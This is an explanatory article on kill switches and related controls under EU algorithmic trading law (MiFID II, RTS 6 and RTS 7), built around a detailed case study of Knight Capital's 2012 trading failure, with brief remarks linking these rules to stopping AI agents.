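# Kill switches in EU algorithmic trading law and what they imply for stopping AI systems

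## How algorithmic trading works and how EU law came to regulate it

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order (whether to send it, when, at what price, for how much) with limited or no human intervention. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms use it for shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments, and most professional trading now uses it. Since January 2018, European Union law has required firms that trade this way to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, which the law calls "kill functionality" and traders usually call a kill switch. Firms must also automatically block faulty orders before they reach a market and monitor their systems in real time. The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II, and in more detailed regulations under it.

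Trading algorithms place orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. EU law lets them trade without that approval, on condition that the firm can limit and stop them. AI agents raise the same problem outside finance, because they carry out chains of actions through software tools without anyone approving each step. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems.

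### One order from decision to execution

Suppose an investment firm decides to buy 10,000 shares in a company. The decision may come from a person or from an investment decision algorithm, which picks what to buy or sell. An order execution algorithm then determines how to carry out the purchase. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the European Commission's detailed rules for firms, distinguishes between these two types of algorithm. Practitioners call the regulation RTS 6.

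A single order for 10,000 shares would probably push the price up, so the execution algorithm slices it. The full order for 10,000 is the parent order. The slices are child orders, here twenty of 500 shares each. Every child order first has to pass the firm's pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on such things as price and size. It then travels to a trading venue, an exchange or similar platform that matches buyers with sellers. The venue keeps an order book, a list of the orders still waiting for a match. Before the first child order arrives, the book looks like this:

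| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10.05 | | 1,000 |
| €10.03 | | 400 |
| €10.02 | | 300 |
| €10.00 | 500 | |
| €9.99 | 800 | |

The child order is an instruction to buy 500 shares at no more than €10.02. The venue finds 300 on offer at that price and matches them immediately. This match is an execution, and it gives the firm a position, since the firm now owns 300 shares and owes €3,006 for them. Nobody is offering the other 200 shares at €10.02 or less, so that part of the order stays in the book as an unexecuted order. The firm's algorithm has not yet sent orders for the remaining 9,500 shares of the parent order.

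The firm can cancel its order for the remaining 200 shares until somebody sells to it, but not its purchase of the 300 it has already bought. If the price drops to €9.90, the firm loses €36 on those 300 shares, even if it has withdrawn all its orders. To get out of the position, it must sell the shares at whatever price buyers then offer. Trading venues can cancel, vary or correct a completed transaction, but Article 48 of MiFID II limits this power to exceptional cases.

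High-frequency trading is a subset of algorithmic trading in which a system reads market data and sends or updates large numbers of orders within a very short time. The system can start, route and execute orders without human intervention in individual trades. If a fault repeats the sequence above thousands of times, a €36 loss becomes a serious one before anyone understands what is happening.

### Orders that come from a client's machine

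The firm whose name is on an order may not have created it. *High frequency and algorithmic trading obligations* (2014), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes direct electronic access as an arrangement in which a client of a venue's member enters orders into the venue's matching system using the member's trading code. The orders may run through the member's own infrastructure (direct market access) or bypass it (sponsored access). At the time, ESMA's view was that a web application whose users all share one channel to the market did not count as direct electronic access.

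MiFID II makes the member firm responsible for trading by clients who use its access to a trading venue. The firm must vet each client, enforce pre-set trading and credit limits, and monitor the trading. The directive prohibits access without these controls. These duties apply even to a firm that runs no algorithms of its own, because its clients may. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that the firm's controls must be separate from any the client operates, and that only the firm may set or change them. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the member firm alone is responsible for compliance.

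The kill duty also covers the unexecuted orders of a firm's clients, so the firm must be able to cancel orders from machines it neither built nor runs. The trading venue must be able to stop one such client's orders separately from the rest of the member's business.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to initiate the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining any trading parameter, confirm orders, or handle transactions after execution.

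Trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets even one parameter of the order. In the example above, the slicing alone would bring the firm within the rules, even if a person had chosen the share and fixed the maximum price. A router that only picks the venue is not covered unless it also sets other parameters of the order, as a "smart" router does. Using software only to alert a trader to an opportunity is not algorithmic trading unless the execution is algorithmic.

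According to ESMA's 2026 briefing, trading can be algorithmic even if a human must approve each order before it reaches the venue. If software proposes a child order of 500 shares at €10.02 and a trader must click to send it, a computer has still determined parameters of the order. A system falls outside the definition only if people determine all of them.

One objection to this reading is that the statutory phrase "limited or no human intervention" excludes very little if it covers a trader who examines and approves every order. ESMA answers that the risk originates in the parameter the computer has set. RTS 6 also gives some support to ESMA's reading. Recital 6 (recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) exempts pure investment decision algorithms from the testing requirements when people execute their orders by non-automated means. The exemption would have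 no purpose if human involvement already took such algorithms outside the regulation. The briefing is not binding, so a court could still disagree with ESMA.

In ESMA's view, a firm must have automatic limits and a means of cancelling all its orders even if a person approves each one.

### The layers of law

The highest-level rules are in two articles of MiFID II, a fairly general directive that member states must write into national law. Article 17 applies to investment firms. Their systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, operate under appropriate trading thresholds and limits, and prevent the sending of erroneous orders. Firms must also have arrangements for dealing with any failure of their systems and notify the authorities that they trade by algorithm.

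Article 48 sets corresponding rules for venues. A venue must reject orders that exceed set volume and price thresholds or are clearly erroneous, and it must be able to halt trading after a large price movement. It must also be able to identify, from flags that its members attach, which orders came from an algorithm and which algorithm generated them. According to Recital 67, the purpose of the flags is to let authorities act in time against a "defective or rogue" strategy.

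The regulatory technical standards sit below the Directive. ESMA drafts them and the Commission adopts them as regulations, which apply to firms directly, without national legislation. RTS 6 covers firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, covers venues. RTS 7 has since come up for revision. According to Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers*, ESMA sent the Commission a package that included new rules on circuit breakers, which a venue uses to pause trading automatically for everyone after a large price move.

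ESMA's guidance is the lowest layer. The briefing of 26 February 2026 grew out of a 2024 review of pre-trade controls by ESMA and national supervisors, which followed a 2022 flash crash on the Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding, and firms need not explain why they depart from it. But ESMA encourages national authorities to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, so a firm that ignores it can expect questions from them.

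The phrase "kill functionality" comes from the technical standards. It appears in RTS 6, whose Article 12 requires a firm to be able to withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, from one venue or from every venue it is connected to. The phrase does not appear in the Directive's Articles 17 and 48, its definition of algorithmic trading, or recitals 59 to 68, which give the reasons for regulating such trading. Parliament and the Council therefore set the aim of resilient systems that do not disrupt the market, and left it to ESMA and the Commission to decide that a kill switch was one of the means. Recital 66 justifies this division of labour for direct electronic access on the grounds that technical standards are easier to amend when technology changes.

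### How the rules came about

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposes its market access rule |
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash: US share prices plunge and largely recover within the hour |
| 3 November 2010 | The SEC adopts the market access rule |
| 20 October 2011 | The European Commission proposes MiFID II |
| February 2012 | ESMA issues guidelines on automated trading |
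| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital, a US broker, loses more than $400 million through a faulty trading system |
| 26 October 2012 | The European Parliament votes on its version of MiFID II |
| 15 May 2013 | Germany's high-frequency trading act enters into force |
| 15 May 2014 | Parliament and Council sign MiFID II |
| 22 May 2014 | ESMA publishes its first proposals for the technical standards |
| July 2016 | The Commission adopts RTS 6 and RTS 7 |
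| 3 January 2018 | MiFID II and the technical standards begin to apply, a year later than first planned |

The EU rules can be only partly a reaction to the failure of Knight Capital, which looks like the kind of event a kill switch is meant to stop. The Commission's 2011 proposal already required algorithmic traders to have resilient systems, trading limits and protection against erroneous orders, which are the core of today's Article 17. ESMA's guidelines also came out months before Knight failed. They were important to the later rules, since recital 63 of the Directive calls for measures that "reflect and build on" them, and Norton Rose Fulbright judged that ESMA's 2014 proposals rested mainly on existing guidance of this kind.

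The flash crash is more likely to have influenced the early texts. Norton Rose Fulbright names it as a source of the worry that algorithmic market makers (firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell) would withdraw when markets became volatile. To address this, the same MiFID II article that requires firms to control their trading systems also requires these market makers to keep quoting for a specified share of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances.

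The SEC proposed the American rule four months before the flash crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it. The rule makes brokers put risk controls between their clients and the market, and it ended "naked" access, in which a client's orders went to an exchange unchecked. MiFID II bans the same practice. The American rule was adopted early enough to serve as a model for the Commission's proposal, but the resemblance alone does not prove that it did.

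The Knight failure could have influenced any of the texts that came after it, including the European Parliament's *MiFID MiFIR Text voted in Plenary on 26 October 2012* (2012), which followed less than three months later, the German act and the final Directive. The German act also had an influence, since one of the two definitions of high-frequency trading that ESMA put forward in 2014 followed the one German regulators were using.

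The wording of the kill duty changed between drafts. In May 2014 ESMA proposed that firms be able to cancel all outstanding orders at all venues with a "kill button". A September 2015 draft, *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), used the term "kill function", and the adopted text uses "kill functionality". By then the duty had also become more selective. A firm must be able to cancel any of its orders as well as all of them, so it must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each one. All of these drafts came after Knight, but the recitals to RTS 6 do not mention the case and much of the material was inherited from older guidance. The evidence that Knight produced the European kill switch is therefore circumstantial.

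The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU, and the kill duty in Article 12 still has the same wording as the EU version. Article 12 appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), a chapter of the UK text from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, and has not changed since 1 January 2021. The only article in that chapter to change is Article 9, on a firm's annual self-assessment. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025) replaced its references to EU law with references to UK rules from 23 October 2025. More change is likely in the rules for trading venues. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) reports that the FCA proposed in July 2026 to move provisions of the UK version of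 RTS 7 into its own rulebook, with a final policy statement expected in the first half of 2027.

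## Knight Capital, 2012: a firm that could not stop its own system

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent millions of orders that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The most complete account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case on 16 October 2013. It traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them, but they have displaced the early guesses. Nanex, a market data company, had suspected that Knight accidentally released its own test software into the live market, as the International Business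 Times' *What follows should strike you as crazy* reported.

### An unused function and a reused flag

The system that failed was SMARS, an automated router that received parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent child orders to trading venues to fill them. SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares as venues executed its child orders and stopped sending orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, but Knight did not retest the function.

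Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100. A working counter stops the router after the tenth execution, but without one the router keeps sending orders for as long as it runs.

This fault did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared to launch a scheme for small investors' orders, the Retail Liquidity Program, on 1 August 2012. Brokers had little time to get ready. The scheme had received approval only a month before, and the exchange issued three other rule changes on launch day (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*).

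Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. It intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new scheme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of software failures, adds that a deployment script failed without reporting an error, but the SEC's order doesn't mention a script. Knight's quarterly filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), placed the installation on 1 August itself. If the SEC's dates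 are right, Knight had several days to find the mistake by comparing the eight servers.

### What the system did to the market and to Knight

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. The defective code processed 212 parent orders. For these, SMARS sent millions of child orders and obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 executions per parent order. Another part of Knight's platform had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

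Later accounts do not always distinguish orders from executions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the security of AI trading agents, gives the figure as more than 4 million orders. The difference matters because a kill switch cannot undo executions.

By the time Knight stopped the system, it had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks (shares it owned) and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others (shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy). Together, the positions came to about $6.65 billion, roughly eight times the value of the Knight shares held by outside investors at the end of June, which was $838.8 million according to Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012.

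In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The exchange reviewed 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a securities industry magazine. Knight had to honor the remaining trades and close the resulting positions in the market.

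Most of the loss probably came from that exit. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's purchases had pushed prices up, and that the firm then had to sell the overvalued shares for less. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, likewise described a fire sale. But Knight was also losing money while the system ran. Nanex found that in one stock, Knight lost about 15 cents on every pair of trades, about 40 times a second.

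Knight Capital (2012) put its loss at $440 million the next day. In its third-quarter results, the firm reported a loss of $461.1 million, which included later related costs. Investors rescued it with $400 million on 6 August. Knight Capital (2012) acknowledged that without new money, the liquidity crisis would have threatened its ability to continue operating. The firm merged with Getco, a Chicago trading firm, the following year.

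### The average rates

Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds. Dividing the totals by that number gives the average pace of the failure:

| Quantity | Total | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | about 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 |
| New position, long and short together | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | about $170,000 |

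The average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have caught few of them. The orders were abnormal because there were so many and because the customers had already received all the shares they wanted.

Trading was more uneven than the averages suggest. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?*, compared NYSE volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent higher in the first minute and 116 percent higher by the third. It peaked at about six times the usual level at 9:58, then dropped sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. These figures cover everyone's trading, so they don't show Knight's exact rate, but they suggest that Knight traded well below its average pace at first and well above it half an hour later. If so, a stop in the first five minutes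 would have prevented more of the damage than the eight-ninths that a constant rate would imply.

The position figures are also net. If the system bought 100 shares and then sold 100 of the same stock, it added two executions and at least one loss-making trade, but nothing to the final position. The $2.5 million a second is the rate at which unwanted holdings built up, not the value of the shares traded each second.

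### Why nobody stopped it

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. At about 8:01, when it began processing some orders for pre-market trading, an internal system generated an e-mail that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of staff. The missed server had caused them, but nobody acted on them or used them to diagnose the problem after the open.

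Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls them alerts and recommends better discipline in sorting alerts by urgency, but more disciplined staff would not have helped unless somebody had the job of reading the messages. The SEC suggested a procedure to make them part of Knight's system monitoring.

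Knight's senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, and the exchange's chief executive said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes". But the staff could not tell where the positions were coming from. The executions were going into the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order.

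The main monitoring tool, PMON, was of little help. It showed positions only after execution, gave no automatic warnings, and did not display account limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. Under heavy volume it lagged and its reports became inaccurate. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at the average rate, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order.

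Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, so those servers now ran Power Peg too. This may help explain the surge in volume towards 9:58, but the SEC's order does not give the time of the repair.

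*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists automated rollback among the controls that Knight needed, but a rollback would have spread the fault faster unless it had also stopped the flagged orders from coming in. Although going back to the last working version is a common response to a bad software update, Knight's earlier version was the dangerous one.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the faulty orders, whatever their cause. It would also have held up genuine customer orders, since SMARS alone handled one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did not find that anyone at Knight had considered the disruption to customers and decided to keep trading.

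It is unclear whether Knight had a kill switch. *Software is infrastructure* lists the lack of one among the causes, and traders interviewed by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues were astonished that nobody had used the kind of command that most firms had. The SEC found, more narrowly, that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, but did not find that halting it was technically impossible. One Knight trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Knight therefore knew how to build an automatic stop, but had not built one for SMARS, the router through which much of its business reached the market.

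### The rule that was already in force

The SEC brought its case under an existing rule, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which had applied since July 2011, with some requirements delayed until that November. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take the firm over a pre-set capital threshold. The controls also had to reject erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that were excessive "over a short period of time". The orders SMARS sent fit these last two categories fairly well.

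Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS. The fault arose inside SMARS, after those checks, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. One price control carried through to child orders. It kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, and the 212 parent orders were of that type.

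Four separate failures contributed to the loss, and the SEC tied them to different parts of the rule:

| Failure | What the SEC found missing | Part of Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A second check of newly installed code, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005 | (b), the general duty to manage the risks of market access |
| Limits | A firm-wide capital threshold that blocks orders, and a check for erroneous orders as they leave the router | (c)(1), financial controls |
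| Detection | Monitoring that included the rejection e-mails, and a review of PMON's lack of automatic alerts | (b), and (e) on regular reviews |
| Authority to disconnect | Guidance on when to take a faulty system off the market | (b) |

A second check of the servers would have prevented the incident. A working limit would have capped the loss without anyone having to understand the fault. Better detection and clear authority would have helped only as fast as people could act. Article 12 of RTS 6, which requires a kill function, mainly addresses the fourth failure, the lack of clear authority. Rule 15c3-5 contained no explicit requirement for a kill function. The SEC derived the need for guidance on disconnection from the general duty in paragraph (b) of the rule.

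Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what the failure had already cost it, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule. American supervisors still check compliance with it. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* lists pre-trade financial controls among the current expectations of FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

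Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before July 2011 and concluded that they were sufficient under the rule. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which because of a drafting error stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

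Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test to generate live quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

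## Kill functionality: what it stops and what it leaves running

If RTS 6 had applied to Knight Capital in 2012, Article 12 would have required the firm to be able to cancel every order its router had waiting on an exchange. Article 12 alone would not have stopped the router from sending more orders, and cancelling orders could not have undone the positions Knight already held. Other EU provisions require firms to be able to switch off a faulty system and to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind.

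### The wording of Article 12

Article 12 of the European Commission's rules requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. A firm that has a working kill function but does not use it during a disaster still complies with Article 12. It may breach Article 16, which requires a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert.

Article 12 sets no time limit for "immediately", although RTS 6 does set one for alerts, which must appear within five seconds of the event. "Immediately" applies to the cancellation, so it does not limit how long a firm takes to decide to cancel. Knight's technology team spent much of its 45 minutes looking for the cause of the fault, and on a strict reading, Article 12 would not limit that delay.

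A cancellation also takes effect only when the message reaches the venue. If the order executes before then, the firm has a position it didn't want. The firm learns exactly which orders it stopped when the venue confirms the cancellations.

The words "as an emergency measure" distinguish the kill function from the ordinary cancelling that trading algorithms do all day as prices move. RTS 6 does not define an emergency, and Recital 9 refers only to cases where withdrawal "becomes necessary". In a letter to the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, the futures industry's trade association, FIA, accepted kill switches but called them "not a panacea". It argued that they should be used only in extreme events when a firm has exhausted all other courses of action.

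Article 12 does not require a firm to try everything else first, and a firm that does will struggle to cancel orders immediately. Knight tried a repair first, and the repair started the defective code on seven more servers. FIA's other argument in the letter is stronger. FIA preferred narrow checks that catch unusual activity before an order leaves the firm, and an order caught there never needs cancelling.

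Article 12 applies "any or all" to both orders and venues, so a firm must be able to cancel one algorithm's orders on a single exchange, all its orders on that exchange, or all its orders on every exchange.

But the duty covers only orders that the firm has submitted to a trading venue. In the earlier example of a parent order for 10,000 shares, the first child order left 200 shares waiting in the book, and the algorithm had not yet sent orders for another 9,500. A kill command cancels the order for the 200 shares, but Article 12 does not mention the 9,500, which exist only as an instruction inside the firm's own system. Article 12 also does not cover orders sent to a systematic internaliser, which is a firm that regularly fills clients' orders itself. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) explains that such firms do this without using a formal trading venue.

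### Why a selective stop needs labels

Suppose a firm has 900 orders waiting on three exchanges. One algorithm sent 400 of them, a second sent 300, and a client sent 200 through the firm's connection. The first algorithm then starts quoting absurd prices. If the firm cannot tell which orders came from that algorithm, it can only be sure of removing them by cancelling all 900, including the 500 sound orders from the second algorithm and the client.

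Article 12 therefore requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for every order it has sent to a venue. According to Recital 9, withdrawal is effective only if the firm always has this information. The firm has to label each order before sending it, because nobody has time to reconstruct the information in an emergency.

Labels also make the kill function easier to use. A trader who suspects a fault but can only cancel everything will probably wait for more evidence, because cancelling everything is certain to harm clients and strategies that are working properly. Cancelling one algorithm's orders does much less harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

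RTS 6 requires a firm that provides direct electronic access to give a unique code to each client and to the client's trading desks and traders. Some clients pass their access on to clients of their own. The firm must be able to distinguish the order flows of these indirect users, but it does not have to know who they are. Identifying each flow by a number is enough for the firm to stop one and leave the others running.

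Labels can be useful even when they don't reveal the cause of a fault. If Knight had labelled its orders by the flag it reused in 2012, the orders from the old Power Peg code would probably have carried the new retail scheme's label. Staff might have blamed the wrong program, as they apparently did anyway, but cancelling every order with that label would have removed the faulty orders, along with some good ones.

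### One decision, several switches

Answering a question from firms on 7 July 2017, ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) said they did not have to connect all their systems so that one button could cancel every order in every asset class, both their own and their clients'. A firm with several trading systems may use a combination of procedures and switches suited to them. However, the firm should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision.

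A bank might trade shares, bonds and derivatives on three separate systems. If the head of risk control decides to withdraw all its orders, an operator at each system presses a switch. This fits ESMA's answer if the operators are at their posts and carry out the instruction at once. It does not fit if the head of the derivatives desk can refuse or wants to discuss it first, because the withdrawal then depends on two decisions.

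ESMA added that a firm with a unified system could put a button at its highest level, with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets. Gradual procedures are hard to reconcile with immediate withdrawal. "Gradual" could mean that the firm cancels one algorithm's orders, then a desk's, then everything, with each step taking effect immediately. It could also mean that the firm may withdraw its orders bit by bit. The first reading is more convincing because ESMA ends by requiring immediate withdrawal "in any case". ESMA's answer, like its briefings, does not bind a court.

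Under ESMA's 2026 briefing, a firm that rents its algorithms should have a contract that lets it suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent or help. The briefing also lists "kill switch logic" among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting.

A kill function has to work when the firm's systems are at their busiest. Article 10 of RTS 6 requires firms to test every year that their trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live systems, so a firm may first use its kill function at full scale in a real emergency.

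Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to cap the number of messages they send to an order book, and cancellations count towards the cap along with new orders and changes. A firm using its kill function to cancel 50,000 orders one at a time could therefore hit its own limit before it finishes. RTS 6 makes no exception for emergencies, so the firm has to allow for a mass cancellation when it sets the limit, or use a single command that removes many orders, if the venue offers one.

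### Five different acts

In everyday speech, stopping a trading system can mean at least five things:

| Act | What it does | What it leaves | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | Removes unexecuted orders from the venue's book | The algorithm, its unsent orders and all positions | RTS 6, Article 12; RTS 7, Article 18(2)(c) |
| Blocking | Keeps new orders from reaching the venue | Orders already in the book and all positions | RTS 6, Articles 15 and 21; RTS 7, Article 18(2)(b) |
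| Shutting down | Switches off the algorithm or the whole trading system | All positions, and orders in the book until someone cancels them | RTS 6, Articles 5(4)(d), 14 and 17(1) |
| Closing out | Trades in the opposite direction until the position is gone | Any loss made on the way out | No express duty; RTS 6, Article 14(2)(g), requires arrangements for managing positions |
| Annulling | Reverses a trade that the venue has already executed | Every trade that the venue lets stand | MiFID II, Article 48; RTS 7, Article 18(2)(d) |

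Traders often use "kill switch" to mean more than cancelling orders. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) defined it as a tool that disables a platform's ability to trade and cancels all its resting orders (those still waiting in the book). FIA recommended a separate tool for viewing orders and cancelling them individually or in groups. Article 12 requires the ability to cancel all or selected orders but does not mention disabling the platform.

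The European Commission also uses the term "kill functionality" in RTS 7, its rules for venues, where the meaning is clearer than in Article 12. Article 18 of RTS 7 gives a venue separate powers to suspend a member's access and to operate "a kill functionality to cancel unexecuted orders". One of the occasions for using the kill function is after a suspension. If killing already included blocking, the venue would not need both powers. It can still be argued that Article 12 must include blocking, because cancelling is of little use if the algorithm immediately sends the same orders again.

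To stop a faulty algorithm completely, a firm has to draw on several articles of RTS 6. Article 5 requires firms to develop and test their algorithms so that they can switch them off where necessary in stressed markets. Article 14 requires the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorder. The main rules for blocking orders are in Article 15, which requires automatic limits, including a throttle that disables the system after too many repeated executions. Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel orders. Under Article 17, it must be able to calculate its remaining exposure in real time and check its own records against those of its venues, brokers and clearing houses.

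RTS 6 does not specify whether a firm should cancel existing orders or block new ones first. If the firm cancels first, the algorithm can send new orders before the block takes effect, so it usually makes sense to block first.

Some of the articles require only that a firm be able to act. For clients with direct electronic access, for example, the firm's systems must enable it to stop a client's order flow, and it must be able to suspend or withdraw the client's access. Article 17 requires the firm to take "appropriate action" when a control that runs after execution detects a problem, but the firm chooses the action, which may include adjusting the algorithm, shutting it down or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

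Only the venue, not the firm, can reverse a trade. RTS 7 requires venues to be able to cancel or revoke transactions when their own volatility controls or trading systems malfunction, but this requirement does not cover a member's faulty algorithm. The member has to rely on the venue's general cancellation policy, which must set out time limits, procedures and a way to resolve disputes. The other party to the trade has usually done nothing wrong and may already have sold the shares. Knight got trades cancelled in only six stocks.

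### Shutting down without causing disorder

Article 14 requires a firm to have written business continuity plans for keeping going or recovering when something breaks. The firm must adapt these plans to each venue it uses, and review and test them every year. The plans must allow for the loss of systems, staff, offices, suppliers or data centres.

The plans must include a policy for using the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or trading system where appropriate, and alternative ways to manage outstanding orders and positions. The usage policy largely makes up for the lack of a definition of "emergency", because each firm decides in advance what counts as one and its supervisor can then compare the firm's actions with its plan. *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, the second chapter of RTS 7, also requires the conditions a venue sets for its members to cover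 a policy on use of the kill function.

The firm needs the alternative arrangements because the algorithm it has just switched off was probably also managing its positions. Someone now has to manage them by other means, such as a separate trading terminal or a telephone line to another broker. The plan must also provide, where appropriate, for trading to resume in good time.

Article 14(3) requires that the firm can shut down its algorithm or system "without creating disorderly trading conditions". RTS 6 does not define disorderly trading, but the earlier example shows how a shutdown could cause it. The order book there held orders to buy 500 shares at €10.00 and 800 at €9.99. Suppose both orders belong to one market maker, which detects a fault and withdraws them. The book now has no buyers. The next person who has to sell must take whatever price someone eventually offers, and other algorithms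 may react to the fall in price by withdrawing too.

Article 12 does not contain this condition, which applies to shutting down an algorithm, not to cancelling its orders. The two actions are hard to separate in practice, because a market maker that cancels all its quotes has left the market even if its software is still running. ESMA's reference to gradual procedures suggests that it expects firms to consider market disruption when they cancel orders too.

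A firm can reduce the conflict by cancelling only some of its orders. If the fault affects only one share, it can keep quoting in the others. If its prices are right but its position has grown too large, it can cancel the orders that would add to the position and keep those that would reduce it. Neither approach helps when the firm doesn't know what has gone wrong. Continuing to trade with an unexplained fault seems more dangerous than stopping in most cases, at least for a firm that makes up a small part of the market.

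### The venue's own kill function

A firm whose connection to an exchange fails can't send cancellations. Its orders stay in the book, and other traders can hit them at prices that go further out of date by the second. Article 18 of RTS 7 therefore requires each venue to have a kill function of its own, for use in three situations:

- A member, or a client with sponsored access, asks the venue to cancel its orders because it is technically unable to do so itself.
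- The order book contains erroneous duplicated orders.
- The venue's operator or the financial regulator has suspended the member.

Only the first of these depends on a request from the firm, so a venue can remove duplicates or a suspended member's orders without permission. The power to suspend is somewhat wider than the power to cancel afterwards, because a venue may also suspend a member at the request of the member itself, a clearing member (a firm that guarantees other firms' trades) or, if the venue's rules allow, the central clearing house. RTS 7 has no express rule on whether the venue can cancel the member's waiting orders in those cases, unless the operator counts as having initiated the suspension.

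A firm cannot treat the venue's kill function as a substitute for its own. RTS 7 requires venues to have a policy on their members' obligation "to operate their own kill functionality", and venues cancel orders on request for members that have lost the technical ability to do it themselves. Each venue's function also covers only the orders on that venue. If a firm has orders on five exchanges and its systems fail completely, it has to contact all five, and its orders on the fifth can keep executing while it is talking to the first.

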